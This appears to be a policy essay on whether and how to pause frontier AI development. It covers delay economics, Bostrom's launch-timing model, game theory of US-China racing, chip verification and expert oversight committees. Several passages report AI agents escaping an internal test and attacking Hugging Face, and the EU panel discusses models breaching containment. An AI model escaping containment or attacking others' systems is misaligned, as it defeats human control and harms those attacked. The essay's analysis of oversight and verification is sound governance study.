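| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
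| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For the higher values of γ, which Jones finds more plausible, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk, but longer lives justify considerable risk. Lost economic growth is therefore a much weaker argument against delay than lost medical progress.

Jones left out delay and spending on safety, so the 29% figure doesn't mean that society should accept such a risk today if it could wait for a lower one. He wrote that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk further and only then apply calculations like his. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse and would therefore set lower limits. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. The original code contained an error.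 In the version corrected in August 2025, pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is now or never, and x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

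(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

In the next model, waiting makes the launch safer. Let p₀ be the risk today, m₀ the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). The best waiting time is

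t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. The formula gives the following waits:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

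The formula recommends the longest waits when the risk is high and falls slowly. If research reduces the risk very quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it barely reduces the risk, they usually gain too little to justify waiting. Lifland's view that safety needs many years of slowdown is therefore compatible with the formula, provided that the initial risk is high. But many people would be shocked that, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula recommends launching when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%.

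Bostrom tests several changes to the assumptions. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, the eight-month delay in the table grows to 2.6 years. The delays are shorter if quality of life is better after the launch, and longer if people dislike risking their lives. Giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

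Bostrom's most important change is to let the speed of safety research vary. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can examine the finished system, then fast progress for about a year, then diminishing returns. He therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers could use safety tests during the pause to decide whether to wait longer. PauseAI instead wants a halt before anyone builds such a system. Bostrom's plan requires developers to contain a finished system while they study it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of an internal test.

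Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting only existing people largely determines the answer, and that those people also care about their children and humanity's future. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, but thinks the view worth examining as part of a more complex one. He also argued that governments come closer to it than to giving all possible future people equal weight. His 2003 paper showed that if future generations do count, even a very long delay can be right when it lowers the risk of extinction. However, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational even when future generations count.

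Others complained that Bostrom compares a long life only with death, leaving out worse outcomes such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. They also wanted him to give more weight to other ways of extending life. He agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger people. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

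### A break-even calculation

A simple illustration makes it easier to see where these disagreements matter. A delay of T years that cuts the chance of catastrophe from p to q pays when

(p − q) × V > b × T,

where V is what a catastrophe would destroy and b is the benefit forgone each year. Measured in lives, V is about 8 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, so that b is 31 million lives a year, and that the delay lasts five years. Waiting then costs 155 million lives.

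In the first case, safety research cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. The expected saving is 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million lives, so the delay is worthwhile. In the second case, researchers learn much less and the risk falls only from 10% to 9%. The expected saving is 80 million lives, and the delay isn't worthwhile. The two cases differ only in q, the risk that remains after the delay. For the delay to be worthwhile, five years of work has to remove more than about 1.9 percentage points of risk, or roughly 0.4 points a year.

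A high starting risk matters mainly because it lowers b, since an AI that will probably kill everyone offers few benefits to lose by waiting. If p is 90%, the expected loss from waiting is only about 16 million lives, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is enough to justify the delay. The same correction would lower b by a tenth in the first two cases, which would not change either answer.

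Under Bostrom's medical assumptions, waiting does much more harm. If everyone who lives to see a successful launch gains centuries of life, the 2.5% of people who die in each year of waiting lose almost everything at stake, so b is about 2.5% of V. A five-year delay would then have to cut the risk by around 12.5 percentage points, and even the first case would not justify waiting. Counting future generations makes delay easier to justify. If V is a hundred times larger and b remains 31 million, the one-point reduction in the second case saves 8 billion expected lives and loses 155 million. People can argue about V and b on moral grounds, but how far a given delay would lower the risk is a factual matter that nobody has yet measured.

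## Whether rivals would comply, and how anyone would know

The case for delay assumes that everyone who could build a dangerous system stops. If one country stops and another carries on, the first gives up its lead and may gain very little safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

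### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists often describe a race like this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
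| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by both pausing. Both can understand this and still be unable to stop. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin made a similar point about the September 2026 promises, arguing that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

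### Why companies cannot simply sign a contract

Two people in this position would normally make a binding agreement, but competitors who do so may break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts treat a deal between competitors to restrict output as one of the clearest violations. A promise to delay a model if a rival delays its own looks a lot like such a deal. Violations can be crimes, and private parties who sue can recover three times their losses.

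Safety concerns may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In the 1970s a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court might treat an AI pause more leniently, but companies couldn't be sure of that.

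Antitrust law still leaves companies some options. Each can delay its own models, as Anthropic has done, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, as they did in July. Agreeing on how to test models is legally safer than agreeing on when to release them. Altman's idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories would be much riskier. Congress could exempt such agreements, but the companies might then use the exemption to protect their prices as well. A compulsory waiting period avoids the problem because the companies would be obeying a law, not making an agreement with one another.

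### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Governments can agree to a moratorium without worrying about antitrust law, but no court can enforce an agreement between two great powers. The moratorium will last only if each side prefers it to racing to develop AI, and many critics think neither would. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China "an enormous advantage" and pointed to Alibaba's plans to develop superintelligence.

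*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) disputes this with a mathematical model. Two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but readers can check the algebra themselves.

The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. The result depends on five variables:

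- **C** is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
- **W** is the winner's advantage. If the rival wins safely, the other state gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- **Δ** is the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- **σ** is technological uncertainty. When it is high, a small lead matters less.
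- **s** is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

If its rival pauses, a state also does better by pausing when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

where B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much a racing state gains on a paused one, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. For two equally capable states q is one half. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the condition becomes C ≥ 1.59. A mutual pause is then in both states' interest if they think losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as winning safely would be good.

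These are the average payoffs on either side of that condition:

| Outcome | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| One races alone: the racer gets | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| One races alone: the other gets | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both states race | 0.28 each | −0.03 each |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whatever the other does. When C is 3, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses (a payoff of 0.50 against 0.33) and by racing if its rival races (−0.03 against −0.19). Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Pausing is the better response to a racing rival only when C exceeds about 8.9.

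Anyone who thinks losing control could cause human extinction will probably put C well above 3. If two governments hold this view, mistrust is a bigger obstacle to a moratorium than greed, and being able to check on each other would help a great deal.

A smaller prize also makes a mutual pause easier. If W falls to 0.7, the condition drops to C ≥ 0.81. An American lead makes a mutual pause harder, because the laggard has more to gain by cutting corners. If the frontrunner would win 73% of the time when both choose the same policy, it should join a pause once C reaches 0.39, but the laggard should not join until C reaches 2.79. On these assumptions, widening the US lead makes China less willing to pause.

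### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies in several ways. It has only two states, each of which decides once and cannot choose a middle course such as pacing. It leaves out elections and companies. The race also ends as soon as one state wins, although in reality the loser might still build its own superintelligence.

A more important simplification for a moratorium is that the model defines pausing as developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, so a state that pauses can still win. The payoff of 0.50 from a mutual pause is an even chance of a safe victory, which a lasting prohibition would not offer. If a prohibition gave both states a payoff of zero instead, C would have to reach about 5.7 before a state preferred it to racing alone.

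C is also a single known number in the model, while real governments act on their own estimates of it. Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This is decent evidence of concern, but a government can fund a small institute without being willing to give up a technological lead.

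*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds secret cheating, which has been missing so far, and the passage of time. In its main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader halts, there are fewer new ideas to copy, so a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up. This gives the leader time to notice and respond.

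The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during a pause because both countries keep acquiring computing power. Gan assumes that this power doubles every six months, so a programme that starts two years into the pause would need only 5.74 months. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If both countries also carry out matching safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

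All these figures come from an invented scenario, and they leave out one of the main drawbacks of monitoring, which is that inspectors might learn secrets. The direction of the effect is more convincing than the dates. In a plan by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause for five years from 2035, far longer than any of Gan's examples would support. Gan also finds that a cheating follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A large American lead therefore makes cheating easier to respond to, even though it makes China less willing to join in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

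### Locating the chips

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide it into three tasks: finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. They consider the first the hardest.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready each method is. A high rating means no technical obstacle remains, a medium rating means the method still needs significant work, and a low rating means nobody has a working prototype. The ratings cover only technology, so a method can score high even if no government has agreed to it.

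Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only about 15% to specific buildings, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a research group working from public records.

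Large data centres show up well in satellite images. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The table compares what a site of each size could do if every chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second. The trillion-parameter model is the earlier example, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

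| H100 chips at one site | Time to reach the 2025 agreement's Strict Threshold | Time to train the trillion-parameter model | Chance of finding the site if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 weeks | High |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 11 months | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 9½ years | Low |

Inspectors are therefore likely to find a site that could, within weeks, train a model close to today's frontier, but they could easily miss one that takes a month to break the Strict Threshold. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

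Tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors has a high readiness rating, while chips that securely report their own location have a low one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these export controls don't themselves verify who uses a chip after the sale or detect its diversion through another country.

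### Declared sites

Once governments know where the chips are, the next step is to gather them in a limited number of registered data centres. This makes the later steps easier because inspectors have fewer places to visit and an operator can cut power to a whole site at once. Barnett and colleagues give it a medium rating. No international agreement yet requires anyone to declare a data centre or move chips into one, and owners who kept chips off the register would go unnoticed unless somebody found them by other means.

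The amount of verification work depends on where governments set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. The 2025 agreement's limit of 16 H100s would cover many more buildings.

### What the chips are computing

At a declared site, inspectors need to know whether the chips are running an existing model, which the 2025 agreement allows, or training a new one. They can monitor power use and network traffic from outside the chips, a method Barnett and colleagues rate as ready. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training job to check that the results match. Controls built into the chips would be more precise and less intrusive, but they have a low readiness rating, as do checks that rely on software alone.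 When inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the surest remedy is to switch the chips off.

These checks only cover chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the checks cannot stop people from improving training methods in a secret data centre and using them there. A company might also use an approved model to do forbidden research. To detect this, inspectors would have to scan what people ask the models and what the models answer. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so this scanning would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every cluster.

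### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Periodic visits, continuous monitoring of data centres and protected channels for whistleblowers all have high readiness ratings. The closest existing arrangement is at Anthropic, where evaluators are embedded at the company's invitation. Neither the United States nor China has the right to send inspectors into the other's data centres.

A right to inspect would be hard to negotiate because an inspector who can see enough to verify compliance may also learn commercial or military secrets. Gan cites researchers who argue that arms control is rare for this reason. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

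Whistleblowers can report what cameras can't show, such as the purpose of a project. They are more likely to expose a large secret programme than a small one, because a large one needs more engineers, any of whom might talk. Whistleblowing also depends on people believing that they will be safe, and people in authoritarian states have less reason to believe this. A lack of reports from a country would therefore be weak evidence that it was complying.

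### Limits on chip production

New chips are much easier to control than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory for these chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site.

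Governments could also stop producing AI chips. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could easily verify such a halt, and rate both detecting new factories and shutting down existing ones as ready. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible now and for the next few years. A halt would not remove the 20 million chips already in use. But it would slow the growth in computing power that shortens warning times in Gan's model, so it might contribute more to a long pause than its effect on next year's training suggests.

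The consequences of a detected violation are less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately do not address them. Scher and colleagues propose starting with sanctions and visa bans, then disrupting the project if necessary. That threat is credible against a small country, but China or the United States might ignore it. The main deterrent for either would then be the prospect of the other resuming the race.

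### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, have not yet agreed on any of these measures. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought these steps important.

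*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical apart from the name Washington uses for AI. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi holds that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Trump therefore seems to put C low and W high, which favours racing. Xi's words suggest more concern, but a country can commit to human control and still develop AI as fast as possible.

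On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

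Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Three days before the meeting, the Trump administration had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

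The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, and regular contact may build some trust. But the channel can't verify compliance, because each side decides what to report and can report only what it knows. For example, no government could have used such a channel to warn another about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own.

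The two presidents' military agreement is also difficult to check, since an outsider can rarely tell from a military operation whether a person approved it. A limit on frontier training would be easier to verify, because that training requires very large numbers of chips in buildings that satellites can see.

### The surveillance objection

Some people object to verification because it might require too much surveillance. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and let companies keep selling access to existing models. He said he had once favoured narrower technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant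 company Neuralink, replied that enforcing the pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

The AI researcher David Krueger answered this kind of objection the next day in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026). He argues that AI depends on some of the most sophisticated devices in existence, which governments can control without watching everybody. With 26 other researchers, he proposes a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. A thief or smuggler couldn't use these chips to develop more advanced AI. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips, and that the plan doesn't require them to trust China.

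That percentage is a forecast of what governments could achieve, and it is far above what researchers have managed so far. Even if it is right, the remaining 0.1% is about 20,000 chips. If they were all in one place and each matched an H100, they could train the trillion-parameter model in about six months. They would more likely be scattered among many owners, who could do much less with them. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave a medium readiness rating to chips that can only run models, not train them, so manufacturers would still need to do significant work before these could replace the chips now in use.

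Krueger is more convincing about a pause that begins soon and covers only the largest training runs. Governments would have to monitor a few chip companies and between several hundred and about 1,300 large data centres. The inspection programme would be big, but most people would never notice it.

Hodak's fear becomes more realistic the longer a pause lasts, as governments set lower caps on compute and restrict more research. Methods discussed for that stage include tracking where researchers work, monitoring their computers, scanning everything people type into an AI model, and limiting sales of ordinary consumer chips. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development, but argue that controls imposed after companies have deployed dangerous systems would have to be much more invasive and might not work. If they are right,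 someone who shares Hodak's fear has some reason to support early limits on chips, as long as those limits end before governments need to monitor home computers.

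## How independent expert committees work and what they may decide

Measuring how much computing power a data centre uses does not show whether the model inside it is dangerous. Somebody has to test the model and interpret the results. The 2023 open letter left this job to outside experts but did not settle what powers they would have. An expert committee independent of the developers can have any of four powers, each with different requirements.

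| Power | Question for the committee | What the committee can't do without | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise evidence | What do researchers know? | Wide expertise and control of its own text | Nobody |
| Warn a regulator | Is there reason to suspect a serious risk? | Information that developers keep private | The regulator, by a deadline |
| Certify a fact | Does this system meet a defined condition? | A precise definition and the right to run tests | Anyone whom a law or contract binds to the result |
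| Block a release | Is this system safe enough? | Full access, legal authority and an agreed level of acceptable risk | The developer, who must wait |

Every committee needs rules about who appoints its members and which financial ties disqualify them, and enough staff to do more than read what others send. The more power a committee has, the more it needs. Experts can summarise published research without visiting a company, but they need to examine a model before they can responsibly approve or forbid it.

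### Summarising the evidence

The group that writes the International AI Safety Report has no power except to summarise. According to the UK government, Britain announced the report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing by the think tank BISI, puts that edition at 220 pages with 1,451 references.

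Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member, while the independent experts kept full discretion over the content. The nominees advise Bengio and promote the findings at home. According to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, Canada chose its chief science adviser and Brazil chose a professor from the University of São Paulo, but Australia's seat was still empty in July 2025.

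This arrangement lets diplomats comment on a sentence but not veto it, which keeps them from softening an unwelcome finding. However, a government doesn't agree to anything by nominating an adviser. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) points out that the experts make no specific policy recommendations. They also can summarise only information that somebody has disclosed.

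### Warning a regulator

The European Union has a scientific panel of independent experts with the right to raise an alarm. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the legal maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one of those countries. According to the Commission's list, eleven current members come from elsewhere, including two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one Chinese researcher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel.

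The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". Members can issue one when they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also issue one if they think a model belongs in the Act's class of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members draft the alert, which they can do on their own initiative, giving their reasons and the relevant facts.
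2. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for it.
3. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it.
4. The AI Office either closes the alert or uses its own powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) adds that an alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as a systemic risk, and its developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the Commission takes every one of these decisions. The experts can make it consider a danger, and that is all they can make it do. The regulation doesn't even oblige the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although it must give them when it refuses the panel a document.

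Getting documents is harder than sending an alert. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of at least 20 colleagues to ask a developer for information. The AI Office can reject the request as unnecessary or disproportionate, or withhold the documents if it fears a leak. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. If 31 members vote for an alert, at least 28 of them could therefore be relying on their colleagues' account of evidence they have never seen.

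The panel also depends heavily on the AI Office, which it is supposed to alert. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and has to agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid. These arrangements make it awkward for the experts to tell the AI Office that it has missed something, though they don't give AI companies any influence.

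By late November 2026 the Commission had reported no qualified alert. The panel had, however, held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement. Members then helped the AI Office by contributing questions to its requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had changed since. At its meeting on 23 November the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects.

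The law may limit what the experts can learn. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. If he is right, even a panel of 60 excellent experts could have to rely on press reports to learn of the next escape.

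### Certifying a fact

A certifying committee answers a yes-or-no question, and a law or contract sets the consequences in advance. The best-known example in AI comes from a deal between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft held rights to OpenAI's technology that would change once AGI arrived, so both companies had billions of dollars at stake, but nobody could measure whether a system met the definition.

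In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the attempts to define AGI. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI when it had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. That is much easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but a very profitable chatbot could meet it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed such a declaration or until 2030, whichever came first.

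The panel seems to have lasted about six months, and there is no sign that it ever made a decision. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or experts. Willison reads this as the end of the clause. He is probably right, because neither company has much reason to have experts check for AGI once the payments no longer depend on it.

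The arrangement's one advantage over the EU's, while it lasted, was that nobody could have shelved the panel's verdict, because the contract already specified the consequences. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so the experts would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it. A moratorium's exit condition would have the opposite problem, because developers would be eager to declare that they had met it, and the certifiers would spend their time rejecting those claims.

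### The proposal for living guidelines

Five researchers, most of them at the University of Amsterdam, wanted scientists to write the standards as well as apply them. In April 2023 they convened a *Summit on responsible AI for science*, with participants from UNESCO's science-ethics committee, the OECD and the World Economic Forum. *Living guidelines for generative AI: why scientists must oversee its use* (Bockting, van Dis and colleagues, 2023) came out of that summit and appeared in *Nature* in October.

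The guidelines are "living" because an independent scientific body would keep revising them as the technology changed. Some apply to people who use generative AI in research, such as scientists, journal editors and funders, who would have to disclose its use and stay responsible for the results. Others apply to developers, who would give the body access to their training data and methods before launching a product. Bockting and colleagues also proposed an auditor with enough computing power to run full-scale models. The auditor would test them for problems such as bias and falsehood, and certify those that met its benchmarks.

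They wanted the auditor to keep its benchmarks as secret as possible, so that developers couldn't tune a model to pass. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* also warns that companies can train their models on public tests. It rejects self-auditing, because bad news about a model harms the company that reports it, and suggests an auditor under a body such as the United Nations. But a developer that fails a secret test can't easily show that the test was wrong, so somebody outside the auditor would need to check the benchmarks too.

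The proposal suited scientific research better than frontier AI development. Journals and funders can refuse work that breaks the guidelines without needing a new law. They have no such power over a company that sells mainly to businesses and the public, and certification is only a recommendation if a developer can do without it. Bockting and colleagues were also concerned largely with errors and bias in a model's output, but an accurate and unbiased model can still break into somebody else's servers.

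### Blocking a release

The power to block exists mainly in proposals. Most of these, such as PauseAI's treaty and the 2025 draft agreement, give that power to an agency or to government inspectors. The licensed outside testers in Amodei's November principles come closest to an independent committee that could stop a company without its consent.

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a launch. The committee's members are company directors, so they have authority and access but not the independence that campaigners asked for.

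Research ethics committees at hospitals and universities can veto experiments on people. But they review thousands of modest studies under written rules, and a researcher who is refused can change the plan and apply again. For new medicines, where the stakes are higher, the US drug regulator asks expert committees to vote but makes the final decision itself. That seems the more natural model for AI, because an agency can hear appeals, defend its decision in court and answer to a legislature, while a part-time group of professors is poorly suited to those tasks.

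In *A+AI*, a survey of threats from algorithms, Byrd (2024) doubts that licensing or moratoriums would accomplish much, because bad actors can ignore them. He thinks licensing might restrain people with few resources but not determined people with plenty. This is a good argument about faked videos, which anyone can make at home. Almost the reverse is true of frontier AI, because the developers with the most resources own the largest data centres and are the easiest to find. A hostile government could still ignore the committee.

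### Google's nine-day council

Google tried a weaker version of the idea in 2019 and abandoned it almost immediately. On 26 March its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced an eight-person Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. It would meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions. Walker (2019), *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, listed facial recognition and fairness among its subjects. The members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the drone-company chief Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

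Many of Google's staff objected to James. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2019), employees called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the people affected. Common Dreams (2019) counted nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders among the signatories. Acquisti resigned. The choice of Gibbens revived a dispute from the year before, when staff had protested against Google's work on military drones, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council, which had never met.

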